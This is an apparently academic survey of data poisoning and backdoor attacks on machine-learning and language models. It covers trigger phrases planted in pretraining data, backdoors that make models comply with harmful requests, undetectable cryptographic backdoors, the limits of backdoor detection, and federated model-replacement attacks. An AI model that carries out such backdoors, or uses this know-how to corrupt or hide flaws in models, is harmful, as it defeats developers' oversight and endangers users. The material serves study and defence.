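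The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the larger models' training sets contained far more clean text. They trained others of the two smallest sizes on half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

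They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

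The nearest-mean classifier behaves differently. With 100 clean points in each class instead of ten, the same two poisons raise the threshold for triggered inputs only to 6.9, and (10, 30) is classified as B again. A fixed number of poisons shifts an average less as the clean data grows. Souly and colleagues note that larger language models also learn more from each example, which may offset this dilution. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so little in the training data contradicts the poison, which probably helps the attacker.

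*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these models were much smaller than the most capable ones and that gibberish is a simple goal. A backdoor that makes a model steal data might need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also tested two other goals, but only by training existing models further. One backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, and another made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

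### Who has to alter the input

Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that "require both training and testing data control". This fits BadNets, where the attacker has to put a yellow square on a stop sign to trigger the backdoor, but some other triggers can appear in test data without the attacker adding them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe semantic triggers, which are features that already occur in some ordinary inputs, such as a rare car colour or an unusual combination of words. They trained a model to classify any film review containing a certain name as positive. Reviewers who write about that person include the trigger without any help from the attacker. In their notation, inputs with a semantic trigger belong to the normal set X, whereas adding a pixel pattern produces inputs outside X.

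In a language model, the trigger can be a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection, in which the attacker poisons the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. The model then produces slanted output, or other output the attacker chose, whenever a user raises a certain topic. The attacker does not need to know who the users are or when they ask.

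Cinà and colleagues use the similar term "semantical trigger" differently, to mean an added change that preserves the meaning of the input, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. An attacker deliberately applies it to test images. They therefore say that backdoor attacks require the attacker to manipulate test inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues say the same.

The statement about training data is also too strong, because Vassilev and colleagues themselves say that an attacker can create a backdoor by controlling the source code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did so by altering the code that computes the loss. A backdoor attack still requires some influence over training, and if the trigger never occurs naturally, someone must also add it to an input.

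The claim that no other attack requires control of both the training data and the test input holds up better. Shafahi and colleagues' attacker has to know the target image in advance but doesn't need to control it. An attacker who poisons a model to make later evasion easier controls both, but could have used either attack alone.

### Poisoning a whole group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that target a group of similar inputs, such as the faces of people in one age range, rather than a single input or all of them. The attacker selects this group, called a subpopulation, with a filter function F, where F(x) = 1 for members of the group and 0 for everything else. The attacker tries to raise the model's error as much as possible on the subpopulation and as little as possible on other inputs.

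In Jagielski and colleagues' attack, a function F selects the inputs to target. F has the same mathematical form as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's predicate. The attack is targeted poisoning if F selects a single point and indiscriminate poisoning if F selects every input. Jagielski and colleagues describe their attack as an interpolation between the two.

In the simplest version, the attacker adds examples from the group to the training data with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the number of clean training images, produced an error rate of 74% on one group while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. Some groups are much easier to attack than others. In a test on photographs of faces, with two poisoned images for every group member, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in the worst-hit group but by an average of 14 across the ten worst-hit groups.

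Unlike Shafahi and colleagues' attack, Jagielski and colleagues' attack works on inputs that the attacker has never seen. They measured the damage only on test images they had not used to make the poison. They criticised an earlier attack on pictures of green cars because it had been tested only on a hand-picked set of images, not on green cars in general.

They count that attack on green cars as an early example of their own method, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list a rare car colour among their semantic triggers. Both descriptions are correct, because green cars are a group within the data and their colour is a feature that activates the behaviour the attacker chose. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues classes subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning, so the attack on green cars could appear there under either of two headings, depending on how its inventors described it.

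### Triggers missing from the training data

Cinà and colleagues say the trigger at test time must normally match the one in the training data exactly. However, *Lilith* (2026), a study of triggers that change between training and use, cites earlier experiments in which backdoors still worked after the trigger's appearance had changed.

How far a trigger generalises depends on the model and on the poison. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor with phrases that resembled the trigger, and the model almost always continued in English. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a reference to section 3.2 of RFC 8472, an internet standards document. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 different phrases showed that the trigger generalised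 more narrowly.

The poisoned data may also not contain the trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FLIP that creates a backdoor by changing only the labels, not the training inputs. Betley and colleagues (December 2025) describe inductive backdoors, in which the trigger may never appear in the training data. A search of the data for a suspicious phrase or pattern would then find nothing, even if the trained model reliably responds to it.

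Such cases easily fit the predicate definition, which concerns only what the finished model does. They fit less well with definitions of backdoor poisoning that require the attacker to insert the trigger into training examples, such as the one Cinà and colleagues use.

### Clean labels with and without a trigger

Whether a poisoning attack uses a trigger is independent of whether it changes labels, although "clean-label" is sometimes taken to mean "without a trigger". *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines both labelling strategies for backdoors. A dirty-label attack changes the label of a triggered example to the attacker's desired output, while a clean-label attack keeps the original label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise treats the type of trigger and the labelling strategy as separate dimensions.

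All four combinations are possible even in the nearest-mean classifier. The table starts from the same twenty clean points each time.

| | Wrong label on the poison | Correct-looking label on the poison |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | Two points at (20, 0) labelled A move the threshold to 6.67, so a clean 6 becomes A | Seven points at (4.9, 0) labelled A move the threshold to 6.01, so a clean 6 becomes A |
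| Trigger | Two points at (10, 30) labelled A move the threshold to 4.33 + 0.6t, so (10, 30) becomes A | Two points at (0, 30) labelled A move the threshold to 3.75 + 0.5t, so (10, 30) becomes A |

In the bottom right cell, the attacker adds the trigger to genuine members of A. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with A, so the attacker can later add it to a member of B to get it classified as A. According to Cinà and colleagues, Barni and colleagues did this with real images, using a faint wave pattern as the trigger. Poison Frogs belongs in the top right cell, BadNets in the bottom left, and Jagielski and colleagues' mislabelled group members in the top left.

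The confusion probably comes from which attacks researchers find worth studying. If an attacker controls the labels, targeted poisoning is almost trivial, because adding a copy of the target with the wrong label is often enough. Vassilev and colleagues note that most research on targeted poisoning therefore assumes clean labels. Backdoor research began with false labels and moved on to clean ones later. Someone who reads the best-known papers on each could easily conclude that clean labels and triggers can't be used together.

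Some surveys blur the terms further. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists "triggerless strategies" among backdoor attacks, which is a contradiction if a backdoor is defined as behaviour that a trigger activates.

### A difference of kind or of number

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls backdoor poisoning a specialised subset of targeted poisoning, since both affect only specific inputs. Fendley and colleagues instead treat triggerless poisoning as a special case of poisoning with a trigger, using an "identity trigger" that leaves the input unchanged. Both classifications are possible because the condition that activates the attacker's behaviour can cover any set of inputs. It can be true of one photograph, all green cars, every image with a yellow square, or every input. On this view, the kinds of poisoning differ only in how many inputs activate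 the attacker's behaviour.

Counting the ordinary inputs affected, however, understates the reach of BadNets. Almost no ordinary photographs of road signs contain the yellow square, so by this count the attack is narrower than Poison Frogs, even though anyone with a Post-it note can activate it on almost any stop sign. Jagielski and colleagues' definitions reflect this. For targeted and subpopulation attacks, they divide ordinary inputs into those the attacker wants to affect and those whose predictions should stay the same. For a backdoor, predictions should stay the same on all ordinary inputs, and the affected inputs are copies of them with the trigger added.

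A more useful test is therefore whether someone can alter an input that the model handles correctly so that the poisoning affects it. An attacker can easily do this by adding the yellow square, but Poison Frogs offers no equivalent because its attack targets a single image of a fish. This difference in kind matters in practice because a backdoor lets the attacker wait until after training to choose which inputs to target.

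Semantic triggers blur the difference between the two kinds of poisoning, because some are harder to add to an input than others. An attacker can easily add a name to a film review or a sticker to a sign, but repainting a car takes more effort, and nobody can change a person's age group. The stronger version of Poison Frogs is also hard to classify. Each of its 50 poisons contains a faint copy of the target image, much as each BadNets poison contains a square, so one could call the whole target image a trigger that only one ordinary input contains.

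An attacker who tries to build a backdoor may end up with a model that also misbehaves when the trigger is absent. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to confine bad behaviour to an arbitrary trigger. It tested models under six different sets of standing instructions, only one of which contained the trigger. Training required an extra penalty to keep the behaviour from spreading to the other five.

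## Backdoor triggers compared with adversarial examples

An attacker can sometimes get the effect of a backdoor from a model that nobody has tampered with. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes such a model misclassify many different inputs. A well-known kind is the adversarial patch, a small image that an attacker computes from a trained model and then places in any scene to get a chosen label. To an onlooker, this attack looks the same as the BadNets backdoor, because in both cases adding the same patch to different pictures makes the model give the same wrong answer.

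The two attacks also have nearly the same objective. Let r be the fixed change and y* the attacker's label. Both attackers want the loss L(x + r, y*; θ) to be low on average over many inputs x, but they vary different things:

- Universal perturbation: minimise the average loss over r, with θ fixed
- Backdoor: minimise the average loss over θ, with r chosen in advance

The backdoor attacker must also keep the model accurate on clean inputs. In the two-coordinate classifier from the previous section, subtracting 6 from x makes the model classify clean members of B as A even without poisoning, while setting t to 30 does so only after poisoning.

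### Claimed differences

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared backdoors with adversarial examples feature by feature, as did Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) in their review of the field, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. Between them, they claim five differences.

| | Universal perturbation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker change the model? | No | Yes |
| Can the attacker choose the pattern freely? | No, it depends on the model | Yes |
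| How large is the pattern? | Usually large | As small as one pixel |
| Must someone alter the input? | Yes | Not always |
| How often does it work? | Less often, especially for a chosen label | Usually more often |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov regard a backdoor with an added pixel pattern as a weaker attack than a universal perturbation, because the perturbation gets the same result without the attacker having to change the model. Gao and colleagues call the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because clean models are vulnerable to it too.

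In return, a backdoor gives the attacker more control over the trigger. The attacker can choose a Post-it note, which is easy to carry and arouses little suspicion, whereas optimisation determines how an adversarial patch looks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel trigger in a classifier for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With that pixel altered, the model labelled 99% of images "hen", while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. In another experiment, a model that read two-digit numbers added the digits when one pattern was present and multiplied them when another was, with about 95% accuracy on both tasks. Other researchers had used adversarial examples to make an unmodified model perform a different task, but their perturbation covered almost 90% of the image.

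Their comparison lists access to the input as optional only for their own attack, which tampers with training code, and as required for backdoors made by poisoning data. But whether the attacker needs access depends on the trigger, not on how the attacker planted the backdoor. For example, someone who poisons a dataset of film reviews can also choose as the trigger a name that reviewers will write anyway, and so doesn't need access to the input.

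### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Some clean models respond to everyday objects much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that adding a small tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a classifier trained on unmodified data predict "tennis ball". They cite a similar finding for deer antlers, which make a model trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to label other animals as deer.

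*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as having a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on clean inputs and some fixed transformation makes it misclassify most inputs of a class as the attacker's label, while a person would still classify them as before. The last condition addresses the objection that a photograph with a tennis ball in it does show a tennis ball, so the model's answer is not clearly wrong. The definition does not mention how the weakness arose. The paper compares it to a software vulnerability, which attackers can exploit whether a programmer introduced it by accident or on purpose.

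They then searched 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet for transformations that met this definition, keeping the weights fixed. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused the model to assign the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the single word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

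These results weaken two of the claimed differences. The 0.9% patch was smaller than a planted trigger that Tao and colleagues used for comparison, which covered 4.6% of the image, and it worked about as often as the road-sign triggers in BadNets. It still contained hundreds of pixels, so the single-pixel backdoor remains the smallest trigger. Some of the 315 may also count only under a generous reading of the definition. One kind of trigger that Tao and colleagues accept replaces half of the image with half of an image from another class. It succeeded in 99.95% of cases on average, which they call unsurprising, and a person might well classify the altered image differently too.

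Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations because, by their definition, a universal perturbation has no particular target label, changes only the raw input and must be imperceptible. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a broader definition that includes adversarial patches, which are visible and have a target label. Under the broader definition, a natural backdoor with a patch as its trigger is the same thing as an adversarial patch.

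A better reason to keep the terms apart would be that natural triggers come from the training data, whereas an attacker computes universal perturbations. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Securing Code Understanding*, a study of language models for programming. They describe natural triggers as ordinary features, such as variable names, that the model has wrongly learned to associate with an answer. In one supporting example, the name "filename" occurs in 3.66% of the samples in a Python dataset, and renaming a variable to it moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in a model's search results.

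Another of their examples supports the opposite view. To make a model classify a piece of vulnerable code as safe, they used the name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", which an optimisation program had assembled. The word "Choice" does not appear in the dataset for that task. Such a trigger could be called a universal perturbation as reasonably as a natural backdoor.

Their results also show that natural triggers can be weak. In defect detection, their success rates ranged from 2.84% to 73.82%, depending on the model and the target label, while planted triggers came close to 100%. In code summarisation, natural triggers worked on average only 5.40% of the time on StarCoder and 7.10% on DeepSeek-Coder, both small versions with just over a billion weights. For code models, these results support Gao and colleagues' claim about success rates.

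### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a trigger that could have occurred naturally. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, since they were still correct. Models trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a test image. The poisoned images were somewhat realistic, and the researchers note that more careful editing could make them look unmodified even to a person.

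From such cases they argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They define a feature as a predicate, such as whether an image shows cat ears. Every trigger defines a feature in this sense, as does every hat, background or patch of grass. In many statistical problems, a defender can find corrupted data because the clean data follows a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and the corrupted points do not fit it. No one has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a defender who has only the dataset has no general basis for deciding that a red square was planted and a tennis ball was part of the scene.

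The argument rests on examples and on this gap in knowledge, not on a proof of impossibility, so it does not rule out defences whose assumptions turn out to be right. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves propose a defence that assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of several attacks. The assumption held clearly in seven of eight cases, and in the eighth it held once they trained on smaller subsets.

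Under this assumption, the method does not distinguish features planted by an attacker from those that occur naturally. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the method will pick out the natural feature. The paper accepts this because the stronger feature would also make the more effective trigger.

### Changing the input and the model together

An attacker who can alter both the model and the input does not have to choose between a backdoor and an adversarial example. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write the combined problem as follows, again slightly simplified:

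minimise, over θ close to θ₀, the average over target inputs x of [the smallest L(x′, y*; θ) for any x′ close to x]

θ₀ stands for the clean model's weights. The attacker pays for a larger change to the input by making it more noticeable, and for a larger change to the model by causing more errors on other inputs. If the model cannot change and there is one target, the problem becomes an evasion attack. If the inputs cannot change, it becomes poisoning without a trigger. If every input must receive the same change and the same label, it becomes a backdoor attack. The formula leaves open how the weights change, so its "poisoning" covers an attacker who edits them directly.

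Small changes to the input and the model can be much more effective together than separately. Pang and colleagues attacked a model that classifies skin lesions, limiting each kind of change to 0.2 on a normalised scale from 0 to 1. The model's average confidence in the attacker's label was about 25% when they altered only the input, about 40% when they altered only the model, and above 80% when they altered both. Since an attacker can move gradually from one kind of attack to the other, it makes sense to ask how much the attacker changed the model as well as whether they changed it.

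The attacker's freedom to choose the trigger is also a matter of degree. In the TrojanNN attack, which Pang and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses the trigger's shape, such as the Apple logo, but computes its colours from the model, then changes the model to respond to the trigger. This plants a backdoor whose trigger is partly an adversarial example.

Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *PatchBackdoor*, went further and let the attacker choose the trigger freely without changing the model at all. They had in mind a camera with something fixed in its view, such as a wall or a car's bonnet. The attacker sticks a computed patch there, where it remains in every image. The model answers normally until a trigger object also comes into view. To find the patch p, they solved this problem:

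minimise α·L(images with p) + (1 − α)·L(images with p and the trigger) over p

The first term compares the model's outputs with its original outputs, so the attacker needs no labelled data. The second term compares the model's outputs with the attacker's label. α sets the balance between the two terms, and when it is 0, the solution is an ordinary adversarial patch. The weights θ stay fixed throughout, but the attacker must be able to read them.

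On three image datasets, the attack worked 93% to 99% of the time. It lowered accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points on the small images of CIFAR-10, which a user would probably notice, but by much less on some larger images. In a physical test, Yuan and colleagues printed the patch on A4 paper, put it below traffic signs and used a toy car as the trigger. The model classified 90.73% of the signs correctly without the car and misclassified all of them with it.

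Whether this is a backdoor depends on what counts as the model. If the model includes the camera and patch as well as the network, it responds to a toy car exactly as a backdoored model would, so it fits the predicate definition. The network alone has no backdoor for toy cars, because the car has no such effect without the patch. One could equally call the patch and the car a single adversarial change made in two steps. Like a fixed context C, the patch changes how the system responds to x without changing θ.

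### Backdoors with a secret key

The best argument for treating backdoors as distinct from adversarial examples comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

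"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the model and produces a key. The second takes an input and the key and returns a nearby input to which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for a tester who can only query the model, and white-box undetectability means that it holds even for one who can read all the weights.

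Their first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output. Otherwise, the original classifier does. Almost no ordinary input contains a valid signature, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

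Like most of cryptography, this construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing other activated inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The required change therefore differs from input to input, so this backdoor has no fixed pattern to compare with a universal perturbation. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights.

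The other main construction does hide from such a reader, but it applies only to certain simple networks. A network of this kind computes m random features of an input x and takes a weighted vote:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An untampered program draws each list of numbers gᵢ at random, keeps it fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, which contains a hidden direction, and keeps that direction as the key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. This also reverses the sign of the whole sum, whatever weights the network has learned. The attacker has tampered only with the random numbers, so the data and the training algorithm can both be unaltered.

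Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting this tampering would mean solving certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and rely on them for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The theorem does not cover networks that also train their first layer, as most do. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether this backdoor would survive further training.

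They give four reasons why such backdoors differ from adversarial examples that arise naturally:

- An attacker can plant one even if honest training would produce a model with no adversarial examples at all.
- Using it requires the secret key, while anyone might find and exploit a natural adversarial example.
- It can get into a model even if the customer verifies that the company followed the prescribed training procedure, because the attacker can manipulate the random numbers.
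- It needs a much smaller change to the input.

According to theoretical work, the change that natural adversarial examples require grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of values in an input, while the change the backdoor needs grows roughly as d^ε for some small ε. For an input with a million values and ε = 0.1, these are 1,000 and about 4, ignoring constant factors.

All four reasons are differences between planted and natural adversarial examples. They do not show that activated inputs are not adversarial examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues write that these inputs can be viewed as such. The requirement for a key is also weaker in the random-feature construction than in the signature-based one, because the attacker adds the same key to every input, which makes the key a universal perturbation. Anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting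 one from the other, then use it on any input.

### Three criteria for a backdoor

The cases above suggest three tests for whether a model's response to a trigger is a backdoor: whether someone planted it, whether it disappears if the developer retrains the model from scratch on clean data, and whether using it takes secret knowledge. Each test conflicts in some cases with how people ordinarily use the word "backdoor".

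| Case | Did someone plant it? | Does it vanish after retraining on clean data? | Does using it take secret knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square in BadNets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malicious training code | Yes | No, if the code stays | No |
| Tennis ball in ImageNet | No | No | No |
| Patch computed from a clean model | No | Often not | No |
| PatchBackdoor | Yes, but in the scene | Probably not | No |
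| Signature checker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampered random features | Yes | No, if the random numbers stay tampered | Yes, until someone sees it in use |

Defining a backdoor as something planted comes closest to the everyday meaning of the word, and it correctly excludes the tennis ball. But anyone who accepts the idea of natural backdoors has to reject this definition. It also fits PatchBackdoor poorly, because there the attacker plants something but leaves the model unchanged. The definition also depends on a person's intentions. If photographers had happened to take many pictures of cats in hats, the model would have learned to associate hats with cats without anyone planning it.

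Retraining a model on clean data can test whether a trigger is a backdoor without relying on anyone's intention. The test works for BadNets, since the network that Gu and colleagues trained on clean signs did not learn to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. Natural triggers seem different because retraining probably would not remove them. Tao and colleagues computed triggers that worked on three models and tried them on five others with different architectures but the same clean training data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the cause lies in the data.

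This criterion fails for two planted backdoors, however. The malicious code in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack makes its own poisoned examples during training, so a developer who replaces the dataset but keeps the code gets the backdoor again. The random-feature backdoor also returns if the random numbers still come from the attacker. Requiring clean code and clean random numbers as well would fix the criterion, but it would then test whether the behaviour would exist without interference, which is close to asking whether someone planted it.

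Retraining can also produce the opposite error. A universal perturbation that depends on one model's peculiarities may stop working after an honest developer retrains the model from a different random start, and it would then count as a backdoor under the criterion. Continuing to train the existing model can't replace retraining from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, including any backdoor it contains.

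The signature backdoor differs from every natural weakness in requiring secret knowledge, but this criterion excludes most of what researchers call backdoors. Anyone who has seen the yellow square can copy it, and a reviewer who mentions the right name activates a semantic trigger without knowing that it exists. Secrecy alone is also too broad a criterion, because an attacker can keep a universal perturbation secret too. However, anyone with the weights and enough computing time can search for a universal perturbation, whereas nobody can feasibly work out the signature key from the model.

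### Whether inspecting the model can settle the matter

The example of cats in hats shows that a model's weights are not always enough to tell whether someone planted a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds realistic pictures of such cats to one dataset, and the same pictures end up by chance in another, otherwise identical dataset. If the two models are trained with the same algorithm and the same random numbers, they will have exactly the same weights, so nobody could tell from the weights which developer had been attacked.

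In practice, the history often leaves traces that an inspector may be able to find. The usual method is to search for a small patch that makes the model give every input the same label, on the assumption that only a backdoored model has one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this is a search for the smallest adversarial patch. The search can miss a backdoor. When they trained a backdoored model to resist small patches other than its own trigger, the search method Neural Cleanse found no patch smaller than the one it found in a clean model. The search also raises false alarms when a clean model has a small natural trigger.

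False alarms were common in TrojAI, a US government competition to detect backdoored models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Some of these models had to separate classes that differed only in a small symbol, so a patch that looked like the symbol could change the model's answer.

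Liu and colleagues try to distinguish the two kinds of trigger by comparing two sets of signals inside the network: those that distinguish the trigger's victim class from its target class, and those that the trigger changes. If the sets largely overlap, they call the trigger natural. For example, a small patch with the eye and beak of a junco makes one clean model misclassify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch works through features that distinguish the two birds. A purple polygon that makes a model misclassify one road sign as another works through features other than those that distinguish the signs.

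Their method removed 78% to 100% of a leading scanner's false alarms, but the scanner then missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. The method also needs some clean examples of every class, not just the model. An attacker could probably exploit its central assumption by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. For example, the method would likely classify a deliberately planted junco's beak as a natural feature.

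Anyone can check whether a particular trigger works by adding it to a set of inputs and counting the errors. Inspection cannot in general show where the trigger came from, and the random-feature construction rules out an efficient test for whether one exists at all, at least for that kind of network. How much the origin matters depends on what the inspector is deciding. Tao and colleagues consider natural and planted backdoors equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a user can work around a model that confuses two similar birds, but should not use one that somebody has deliberately corrupted.

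## Corrupting training data compared with corrupting gradient updates

A malicious participant in federated learning can falsify its training data, which is data poisoning, or the update it sends to the server, which is a gradient attack. Gradient attacks are one of the two things that writers call model poisoning.

An attacker who corrupts gradient updates can reproduce the effect of any data poisoning attack. It is much less obvious whether data poisoning can reproduce the effect of any gradient attack, and researchers have reached different answers for different kinds of model. If it can, the two attacks differ only in the access they require; otherwise, gradient attacks are more dangerous.

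### Three ways for one participant to cheat

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, define the options precisely. ("Byzantine" is the traditional word in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user n keeps a local model θₙ and the server keeps a global model ρ. With one common choice of penalty, training minimises

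Σ Lₙ(θₙ; Dₙ) + Σ λ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

The first sum measures how badly each local model fits its user's data. The second penalises local models for straying from the global one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In each round, the server sends out ρ. Each user updates the local model and reports the gradient of the penalty with respect to ρ, and the server moves ρ against the sum of the reports. A dishonest user has three options:

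- Data poisoning: the user makes up a dataset, then carries out every computation as instructed.
- Model attack: the user sets the local model to a made-up value in every round, then computes the gradient from it correctly.
- Gradient attack: the user reports any gradient that some local model could have produced, and may report a different one in each round.

With the penalty above, some local model could produce any gradient at all, so the restriction in the last definition excludes nothing.

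*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) describes how a gradient attacker can imitate a data poisoner by computing the gradients that the poisoned dataset would give and sending them.

Under these definitions, a participant who poisons its own pictures of stop signs with yellow squares but computes its update honestly is committing only data poisoning. If the participant multiplies the update by 100 before sending it, the attack becomes a gradient attack, although the poisoned pictures still determine the update's direction.

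### Model replacement

Multiplying an update is effective because the server averages the updates. Suppose 99 of 100 participants report an update of 0. If the last one reports its true update of 1, the model moves by 0.01, but if it multiplies that update by 100, the model moves by 1.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, built an attack on this arithmetic and presented model poisoning as a new class of attack. Let G be the current global model, X the backdoored model that the attacker wants, n the number of participants and η the server's learning rate. The attacker submits the model

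(n/η)·(X − G) + G

Near the end of training, the honest participants' changes roughly cancel out, so the server's averaging moves G close to X. In the experiments, n/η was 100.

To replace the shared model with a backdoored model X, the attacker first trains X on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples. In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten chosen at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. After a single attacker took part in one round, the model mislabeled almost all such cars without losing accuracy on its main task. The backdoor then gradually faded. Data poisoning alone failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

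The gap was larger for a model that predicts the next word a person will type. Eight attackers among about 80,000 participants were enough for 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. The paper gives two figures for what data poisoning needed, 400 attackers in one place and 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) in another. Even the lower figure is 50 times as many attackers.

But data can sometimes produce an equally large update. In the one-weight model with w = 0.5 and x = 2, the label −1 gives a slope of +8. A participant who wants to report +800 without falsifying the computation can label the example −199, since 2·(1 + 199)·2 = 800. If the server's rules allow any number as a label, this participant gains nothing by lying about the gradient. But if x is fixed at 2 and labels must lie between −1 and 3, a participant who computes the gradient correctly can't get a slope above 8, and only one who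 falsifies it can report 800.

### When data can do what gradients can

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, data poisoning can achieve whatever a gradient attack can. The conditions are:

- Each user's loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The learner can recover a user's preferred model. If a user supplies enough data labelled according to some model, the user's local model comes as close to it as desired, with high probability, whatever data the other users supply.
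- The penalty that ties local models to the global one is of a standard type, such as the squared distance above.
- The server's learning rate is constant, and the attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed value.

Then, by the theorem, a gradient attack can bring the global model to a chosen target if and only if, for every ε > 0, some poisoned dataset can bring it within ε of that target.

The proof uses model attacks as an intermediate step, as a small example shows. Suppose there are ten users, each with a one-weight model, and λ = 1. Nine are honest and have so much data that their local models stay at 0. The global model settles at the mean of the ten local models, and the attacker wants it to settle at 1.

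A gradient attacker has to cancel out the honest users' gradients. When ρ is 1, each of the nine honest users reports a gradient of 2·(1 − 0) = 2, for a total of 18, so the attacker must report −18. The equivalent model attack uses a local model θ whose correct gradient is −18. Solving 2·(1 − θ) = −18 gives θ = 10, and the mean of nine zeros and a 10 is 1. To turn the model attack into data poisoning, the attacker submits examples labelled by a model with weight 10, such as x = 1, y = 10. The penalty pulls the attacker's local model back towards the global one, but adding examples weakens this effect. The global model reaches 0.53 with one example, 0.91 with nine and 0.99 with 90.

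The general proof uses the same approach. The hardest step is to show that a small error in the attacker's local model causes only a small error in the global one.

For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that one poisoned example is always enough. In the example above, x = 1, y = 19 brings the global model to exactly 1. The size of the required input grows in proportion to the number of users, N, and the size of its label in proportion to N², so a simple check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead spread the effect over many ordinary-sized inputs, but the number needed grows as N².

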